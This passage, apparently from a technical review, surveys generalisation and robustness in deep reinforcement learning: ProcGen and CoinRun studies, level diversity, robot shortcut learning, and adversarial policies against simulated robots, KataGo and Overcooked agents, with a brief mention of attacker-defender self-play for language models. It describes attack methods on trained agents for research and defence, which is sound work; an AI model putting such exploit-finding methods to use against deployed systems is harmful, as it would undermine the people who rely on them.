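An Atari agent sees nearly the same screens each time it plays a game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) introduced the 16 ProcGen games to prevent this. In each game, a program randomly determines each level's layout, the pictures used for objects, and where and when those objects appear. Researchers can train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on others from the same generator.

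Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 game levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did far better on their training levels than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. They think the mix of levels acts as a curriculum, in which what an agent learns on one level helps it with another.

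They also trained agents in a way that resembles Atari, with levels always in the same order and a return to the first level after any failure. In most games the agents mastered the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Playing the levels in random order revealed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) had already warned that an agent that plays a game well may have found good actions for only a tiny fraction of the game's possible observations.

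The Atari policies in the earlier sections may likewise depend on details of a few familiar screens. Those details could still be robust, since an agent can memorise a layout from large, bright objects.

Network design also matters. NatureCNN, the DQN-style network that could memorise the most levels in Song and colleagues' scenery experiment, almost completely failed to train on ProcGen. Larger versions of IMPALA learned faster and did better on new levels. Repeating Korkmaz's experiments with varied levels would therefore probably require a different network, which would make the results harder to compare with those from Atari.

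### What a CoinRun agent detects

A good score on new levels doesn't reveal which patterns an agent uses. To find out, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied a PPO agent that had trained on CoinRun for about two billion steps. Besides choosing actions, its network estimates the chance of finishing the level, with later success counting for slightly less. They looked for the features behind this estimate in four steps:

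1. They sampled a few thousand observations from the agent's play and recorded the activations $a$ in the third of the network's five convolutional layers.
2. They calculated how much each activation contributed to the estimate $F(a)$, using a method called integrated gradients:

$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha\right) \odot a$$

3. They compressed the layer's 32 channels into a few combinations that accounted for most of these contributions.
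4. For each combination, they looked at the parts of the screen that activated it most strongly and gave it a name.

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The contributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. The plain gradient at $a$ would miss an activation whose effect has already levelled off, whereas the integral includes the whole rise from zero.

The combinations responded to recognisable objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To test whether the agent depended on these features, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights to stop later layers from receiving the buzzsaw feature. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. This is stronger evidence of dependence than a map of important pixels.

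But when the buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit had caused only about 39% of the extra failures that invisible buzzsaws caused, so the agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the method hadn't found. A list of recognisable features can therefore leave out patterns that an attack could exploit.

### More levels, clearer features

Hilton and colleagues couldn't find any interpretable features unless the agent had trained on many levels. Their *diversity hypothesis* is that a network usually develops interpretable features for a kind of pattern, such as colours or objects, if and only if those patterns vary enough in training. The game CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the layer with interpretable features was the one that located objects. Earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised combinations of colours, which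 fits the hypothesis because the game has only a handful of low-level visual patterns.

To test the hypothesis, they varied the number of training levels, using seven different numbers and training two agents for each. Two researchers then rated each agent's features. For each number of levels, the table shows the average of the two agents' success and of the four sets of ratings.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
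|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so differences in training performance don't fully explain the difference in features. For the agent trained on 100 levels, the estimated chance of success rose smoothly during a level, as if the agent had memorised how many steps were left. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects, similar to the scenery that Song and colleagues had isolated.

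The ratings are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters weren't told the number of levels but could partly guess it from how smoothly the estimate rose, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The link with generalisation is also looser than the overall trend suggests, since between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose by 11 points with no increase in interpretable features.

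A recognisable feature can still serve the wrong goal. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original CoinRun, in which the coin is always at the end of the level, so adding levels does not separate the two. Hilton and colleagues give an example of the resulting ambiguity. If the network's estimate should rise by two points when the end comes into view, the network can add one point for the coin and one for the long wall beside it, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Both give the right total in every training level.

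### How much variety is enough

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied four games with two to eight players. They trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on 100 others. In every game, the gap in performance between training and new levels shrank as the number of training levels increased, and it was close to zero at about 1,000 levels.

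Varying the training environment had a drawback in some games. In Capture the Flag, a team game, the agents were rated with the Elo system used in chess.

| Training levels | Elo on a training level | Elo on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 |

On a level that all the agents had trained on, the agents trained on 100 levels were 121 points ahead of those trained on 10,000, so they should win about two matches in three, but on new levels they were 121 points behind. McKee and colleagues also point out that the number of levels is only a proxy for variety, because levels can differ in ways that don't matter to the agents.

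How often agents encounter an important situation in training can matter more than how many layouts they see. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a maze with one shortcut. In each episode, the shortcut was open with a fixed probability. Otherwise, a pink wall blocked it and the agent had to take the long route. All the agents quickly learned the long route. By the end of training, agents trained with the shortcut open in 10% of episodes used it in only about half of the test episodes where it was open. Agents trained with it open in 30% or more of episodes used it nearly every time.

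Liu and Borisyuk also measured how strongly the network responded to the pink wall. For each unit in one layer, they compared maps of its average activity across the maze with the shortcut closed and with it open. Early in training, the response was strongest in the agents that saw the wall most often. By the end, it was stronger in agents that saw the wall less often but had learned to use the shortcut. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using a cue to plan a route strengthens the response to it more than seeing it often does.

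This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the colour. When the wall disappears, the agent also sees further through the gap, and an agent that takes the shortcut moves and turns differently from one that doesn't. Painting the closed wall white would show how much of the response depends on the pink colour.

### Randomising levels and choosing them

*Domain randomisation* is the simplest way to add variety. Before each episode, the training program draws the environment's settings at random from a chosen range. The settings can be visual, such as textures and camera position, or can affect what happens, such as friction or the position of a wall. *GriddlyJS* (2022) describes the method as data augmentation applied to whole environments instead of images. In Liu and Borisyuk's maze, a very small example, the random setting changes where the agent can go. Raising the share of open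 shortcuts from 10% to 30% doubled how often agents ended up using them.

Randomising visuals doesn't guarantee better visual features. Hilton and colleagues retrained their CoinRun agent with randomly generated images for the game's objects, and separately tried adding noise to the frames. To examine the features, they used gradient descent to adjust an image until it strongly activated chosen units, a technique that produces recognisable patterns in many image classifiers. For CoinRun agents it produced clouds of colour, and neither randomising the objects nor adding noise made a noticeable difference. A brief attempt at adversarial training didn't help either.

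Random levels can be too easy or impossible, so other methods choose levels that the agent can still learn from. A common measure is *regret*, the difference between the best achievable return and what the agent gets. The best achievable return is usually unknown, so some methods estimate regret from the agent's own episodes $\tau$ in a level $\theta$:

$$\text{regret}(\theta) \approx \max_{\tau} V^{\theta}(\tau) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[V^{\theta}(\tau)\right]$$

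$V^{\theta}(\tau)$ is the return of one episode. Suppose an agent plays three levels four times each and scores 0 every time on the first, 10 every time on the second, and 0, 10, 0, 10 on the third. The estimated regrets are 0, 0 and 5, so the agent trains on the third level. A method that looked for the lowest return would pick the first, which may be impossible. However, the estimate misses levels that the agent has never solved but could learn to solve, because their estimated regret is also zero. PAIRED, an early method, instead compares the agent with a second, expert agent.

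This kind of selection can give rare levels more weight, which is how the mouse in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment learned to go to the cheese from only 1% of its training levels.

High-regret levels can also be nearly identical, so that training on one makes the others redundant. In *Generalization through Diversity*, Li, Varakantham and Li (2023) therefore measured how much an agent's states and actions differed between levels, and favoured levels unlike those already in the training set. On three benchmark problems, choosing levels by this difference alone worked better than choosing by regret alone, and combining the two worked best.

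### Robots that follow the camera

More data doesn't help if irrelevant details in each new situation reveal which actions to take. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot demonstrations, combines many smaller datasets that different groups recorded in their own surroundings. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on this collection in a simulated scene. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the smaller datasets, all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another. Xing and colleagues attribute this to *shortcut learning*, relying on something irrelevant to the task, such as the background or camera angle, because it went with certain actions in training.

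They analysed a simple case in which a training set consists of two halves that share no tasks and no camera angles. Within each half, every task appears equally often from every angle. They measured how much the angle reveals about the task on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

Here $C$ measures variety by summing the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and of the angles in each half. With one task and one angle per half, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$. With eight of each, each of the four entropies is 3 bits, so $C = 12$ and $\bar{I} = 0.25$.

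This makes variety within each half look more protective than it is. The angle still shows which half an image comes from, which rules out half of the tasks. The shared information is one bit in both cases, and $\bar{I}$ falls only because that bit is a smaller part of the total variety. The halves have to overlap to remove the link. Xing and colleagues' bound for overlapping sets reaches zero when the sets share all their tasks and angles.

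In simulation, Xing and colleagues tested three kinds of policy on combinations of task and angle that were absent from training. The policies failed completely when the angles varied little within each half of the training data or when the two halves were far apart. Widening the range of angles in each half, or bringing the two ranges closer together, gave all three some success. Xing and colleagues also raised the number of angles from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own angle. This made the training set more varied, but the angle now identified the task exactly, and the success rate of one policy, MiniVLA, fell to zero.

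They found the same problem on a real robot arm running the π0 policy, which had learned one instruction from camera A and another from camera B.

| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score (0 to 1) | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two instructions, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

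The last row uses *image augmentation*, which alters recorded images while keeping the matching actions. An image-generating model redrew every picture from the other camera's position. This required no new demonstrations, and the policy did better with the third object even though neither of the original objects had been filmed from a second camera.

These policies learn by imitation, and a different camera position changes the image far more than an adversarial perturbation does. The results show that variety in training can remove a spurious cue, but they don't measure non-robust features.

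### Different pictures, different rules

An environment's appearance and its rules can vary independently. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, separate these kinds of variety by building each environment in three layers: one for the rules and rewards, one for what the agent can observe, and one for how the observation looks. They tested ways for language-model agents to improve by revising their own prompts or code. Methods that gained about 8 points on six environments gained only about 3 when applied to all 36. This result provides little evidence about learned features, because these methods don't change the network's weights.

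Zhu, Jin and colleagues (August 2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, trained the weights of models that take images and text, using a pool of 200 puzzles, games and navigation tasks. Adding more types of environment to the training set didn't steadily improve performance, and sometimes lowered it. To test whether conflicting rules were the cause, they made a text version of the same environments. Training one model on a mixture, instead of a separate model on each environment, lowered average performance by 1.3% with text and by 10.7% with images. The rules were the same in both versions, so the larger drop with images must come from how the environments appeared to the model.

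Zhu and colleagues argue that researchers should measure variety by what an agent has to do, rather than by surface features such as task descriptions, as they usually do. They used a language model to break recorded play into abilities, such as identifying a target's position. Then they chose environments one at a time, favouring those that added new abilities and avoiding any that resembled earlier choices or pushed the model's weights in the opposite direction to them. The table shows results for the smaller of their two models on 30 environments they did not use for training.

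| Training environments | Single-step success | Multi-step score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 available | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 at random, spread over categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Training used 7,680 samples in each case, or about 45 per environment with 170 environments and 256 with 30, so the model trained on the full pool may have done worse partly because it had too little practice on each environment. But training on the random 30 used as many samples per environment as training on the chosen 30, and still gave no better overall results than training on the full pool. The choice of environments evidently mattered, as well as the amount of training on each.

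### Do varied levels protect against attacks?

Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on three ProcGen games, using 200 levels of each, and then attacked them with PGD on both the training levels and new ones. The table gives the scores of the PPO agents that had no robust training.

| Game | Levels | No attack | 1/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | Training | 30.20 | 25.72 | 8.79 |
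| | New | 26.09 | 22.53 | 8.51 |
| CoinRun | Training | 8.31 | 6.36 | 3.32 |
| | New | 6.65 | 5.22 | 3.36 |
| Jumper | Training | 8.69 | 6.61 | 3.42 |
| | New | 4.22 | 3.90 | 3.15 |

At a radius of 1/255, the ProcGen agents lost 15% to 24% of their score on the training levels, while standard DQN agents on Atari lost almost everything. The varied levels could explain this difference, but the learning algorithm and network could explain it just as well. Oikarinen and colleagues' A3C agents lost only about 1% in BankHeist and 10% in RoadRunner, even though they trained on ordinary Atari games without robust training.

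In Fruitbot and CoinRun, the attack reduced scores by nearly the same proportion on new levels as on familiar ones, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the fragility. An agent could also do well on new levels without being robust. In CoinRun, the standard agent and one trained with RADIAL scored almost the same on new levels without an attack (6.65 and 6.66), but under a 5/255 attack the standard agent fell to 3.36 while the RADIAL agent still scored 6.67.

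Oikarinen et al. always used 200 levels, so their results can't show whether more levels would have helped. Cobbe et al., Hilton et al. and McKee et al. varied the number of levels, but they measured success on new levels and didn't attack the agents. Hilton et al. raised the question of whether the features that arise without diversity are the non-robust ones, and whether they remain when diversity is present.

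There is some reason to expect non-robust features to remain. Hilton and colleagues suspect that even their best agent recognised objects from small configurations of pixels, a method that works on normal frames but is unpredictable on other images. In one frame, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of all contributions to the agent's estimated chance of success. In another, the agent apparently mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimate rose from 95% to 98%.

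The 14 agents in Hilton and colleagues' comparison are available to download, so others could test this without training any agents. They would attack each agent with PGD at several radii on its own training levels, where all 14 almost always succeed. If agents trained on more levels withstood larger perturbations, that would mean variety reduces fragility as well as improving generalisation. If they did no better, other kinds of variety might still help, because adding CoinRun levels changes how the objects are arranged much more than how they look.

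## What happens when the adversary is a player in the environment?

Other players are also part of a training environment, and a hostile one can use legal moves to create situations that an agent handles badly. The attacks on SA-DQN policies tamper with the agent's observations, but this kind of adversary leaves them accurate.

### An opponent that falls over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked agents in contests between two simulated robots. The contests were a penalty kick, sumo wrestling and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. Each agent observes its own body and the position of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained by *self-play*, in this case against older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps.

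Gleave and colleagues froze the victim's policy and trained an adversarial opponent against it. The opponent trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and had no access to the victim's weights. Zhang and colleagues later also froze the victim's policy when training their adversary, which perturbs the victim's observations.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It never stood up but dropped into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. A blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the adversary's success. These two blockers are controls, like the random noise in the definition of a sensitive direction.

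Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its position with fixed values typical of the start of a game.

| Runner | Games won by the normal blocker | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Can't see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

This test comes closer than most of the Atari tests to showing that a policy relies on a useful but exploitable feature. Seeing the blocker helps the runner in ordinary play, the runner's policy depends on it, and the adversary exploits that dependence. However, the test shows only that the blocker's position is useful as a whole. The specific response that the adversary exploits could still be a useless by-product of training, as in Goh's mixed features.

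The attack was less reliable in other contests. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring instead. One of the three victims fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary beat the other two less often than ordinary opponents did. The adversary also did much worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because it controlled 15 of the victim's inputs rather than 24, which would fit the linear argument about many small changes adding up. But a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison can't show how much the number of inputs mattered.

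Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. One that trained against either opponent at random did better, though the normal blocker still beat it in 57% of games, up from 48%. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did so by lying in the way and tripping the runner. Retraining therefore seems to have made the runner harder to confuse.

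### Beating superhuman Go programs

The robots played worse than people would, so stronger agents might not have such weaknesses. Go is a good test of this because KataGo, a leading open-source program, is far stronger than any human player. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

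Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. An adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played an early version of KataGo that did no search, then faced stronger versions and more search as its win rate rose.

The first adversary exploited a quirk in how games end and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A hard-coded rule stopped it completely. The second exploited an error in how KataGo evaluates the safety of large groups of stones that form a ring. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which is a superhuman level. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%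 for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the group.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it exploits a specific weakness rather than playing Go well. The weakness extends beyond one network. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

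From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

### Three defences and new adversaries

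Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each:

- **Known attacks.** KataGo's developers continued their training for another year and added positions from newly found attacks.
- **Repeated rounds.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the hardened KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.
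- **A different network.** KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board mainly from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The last column of the table gives the computation spent on training the adversary as a share of the computation spent on its victim.

| Defence | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Computation |
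|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Known attacks, to December 2023 | New, with a different weakness | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known attacks, to May 2024 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Known attacks, to May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Repeated rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Repeated rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
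| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is misleading because the transformer had relatively little training and the figure includes the compute used to train the original adversary. The extra training needed to beat the transformer took about 73% as much compute as training the transformer.

Each defence worked against the adversaries it was built to resist. In the repeated rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in over 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the next adversary found another version of the ring attack, with a different size or arrangement of stones. People can easily defend against all of these versions and notice little difference in difficulty between them.

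The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. However, the hardened network lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from. It was also slow to build, because training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for language models. Self-play between attackers and defenders steadily improved robustness on held-out tests, though the attackers also often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

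The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later combined convolutional and transformer blocks, alternating them in one network. They let the original adversary play on from 24 positions that already contained a ring. It won 23.9% of games against the mixed network and 70.4% against a convolutional one with the same number of blocks. That is a large improvement, but they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, and a retrained adversary still beat it.

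KataGo has changed a lot since these attacks. Its training site lists stronger networks released up to April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports the release of transformer versions in mid-2026. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train new adversaries against them. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that hand-made training examples have taught it to correctly judge the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved.

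### What self-play leaves out

An idealised form of self-play leads, in theory, to a strategy no opponent can exploit, but in practice an agent that plays copies of itself meets only the situations those copies create. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the 2024 study, Wu explains that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play and that KataGo's knowledge of ordinary groups doesn't carry over to them well enough. Ring-shaped groups also have an enormous number of variants, depending on the size of the ring, the groups inside and outside it, and how close each is to capture. An adversary needs to find only one variant that works, so it has little reason to explore the others.

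The weakness more likely comes from the rarity of rings in training games, whether humans or programs play them, than from self-play, which Tseng and colleagues also suspect. Ju and colleagues tested a convolutional network that had learned from a million human games, without self-play, and it still lost 70.4% of its games from ring positions.

If so, a more varied set of opponents might help, just as more varied levels help agents on new levels. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two methods that treat the opponent as one of the things to vary. MAESTRO chooses levels and opponents in pairs, because an opponent's difficulty can depend on the level. MADRID searches for game settings in which a trained policy fails, without training an adversary. Tseng and colleagues recommend methods that keep a population of strategies to train against, but they didn't test any on the ring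 attack.

### Changing the starting state

An adversary can also act only before the game begins. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in pots, dish up the soup and deliver it. One policy controlled both cooks. The adversary could make up to three changes to the kitchen at the start, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Every altered kitchen had to be one the cooks could have produced in normal play.

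To choose the changes, Wang and Liu recorded ordinary games and estimated how much each change would lower the probability of the agent's usual action $a_t^*$:

$$J(\hat{s}_0) = \sum_t \frac{\partial\, \pi(a_t^* \mid s_t)}{\partial s_t}\,(s_0 - \hat{s}_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the normal kitchen, $\hat{s}_0$ is the altered one, and the derivative covers only the inputs that describe the kitchen. The attack combines the changes with the highest scores, leaving out any that often occur in ordinary play. It follows the same reasoning as gradient attacks on pixels, but is restricted to objects that someone could put in the kitchen.

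Training on the altered kitchens doesn't always work, because an agent that never delivers soup gets no reward to learn from. Wang and Liu's method, *boosted adversarial training* (BAT), therefore has two stages. The first uses supervised learning to make the agent act in altered kitchens roughly as it would in the normal one. The second continues reinforcement learning on a mix of the normal kitchen, kitchens the attack selects and randomly altered ones.

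The table gives the average score over the six kitchen layouts they tested.

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, with extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Varied partners, then extra self-play | 393 | 76 | 32 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT after self-play | 418 | 249 | 164 |
| BAT after varied partners | 454 | 293 | 194 |

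A few misplaced onions and dishes lowered the self-play agent's score by 95%, and even random changes lowered it by 88%. Training with RADIAL helped slightly under attack but lowered the normal score by a third. That training covered input changes of up to 1/255, and a new onion on a counter changes the input by far more.

Most of BAT's benefit seems to come from the altered kitchens, since an agent that simply trained on the same mixture of starts reached 129. In two of the six layouts, that agent did better under attack than BAT after self-play. Training with varied partners also made agents more resistant to the attack than self-play did at first, but most of that advantage disappeared after extra self-play.

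BAT is far from full protection, because the changes chosen by the attack cut its scores by more than half. Wang and Liu also used the same attack method for training and testing. The Go results are a reason to test BAT with a different search for harmful kitchens before relying on these scores.

### Are these non-robust features?

Ilyas and colleagues' definition allows any set of permitted changes, so it could in principle apply to legal moves. But it assumes that the correct answer stays the same. That assumption holds when a Pong frame is brightened by one grey level, because the ball doesn't move. It may not hold in Go, where adding one stone can change who is winning.

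The Go weakness looks more like reliance on a spurious cue. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo relies on patterns that are right for ordinary groups but wrong for rings. The adversary also needs many moves to reach a position where those patterns fail. Tseng and colleagues describe the problem as KataGo's failure to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. On that view, the network lacks a robust feature rather than depending on a fragile one.

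Wang and colleagues found some evidence of where this happens in the network. They compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25 and then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed those channels in a similar way. These results link the channels to the weakness, but they don't identify the cue that KataGo uses instead.

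The runner in You Shall Not Pass is a stronger example of a policy relying on a non-robust feature, and Gleave and colleagues suggest this explanation, citing Ilyas and colleagues. Observing its opponent's position helped the runner in normal games and hurt it against the adversary. But the adversary moved its whole body, which is a large change. In Overcooked the changes were small, involving at most three objects, and BAT's scores show that agents can still cook well in the altered kitchens. Wang and Liu didn't test whether the patterns behind the failures were useful in normal play.

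In the Go and robot experiments, as in the Atari results, the defences worked mainly against the attacks the agents had trained on, but for a different reason. SA-DQN can train against a bound on every perturbation within its radius. Nobody can compute such a bound over all the legal ways a game of Go might unfold, so KataGo has to generalise from examples. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a policy can withstand changes of one grey level, but are more relevant to rotated frames and other changes that the training penalty never covered.
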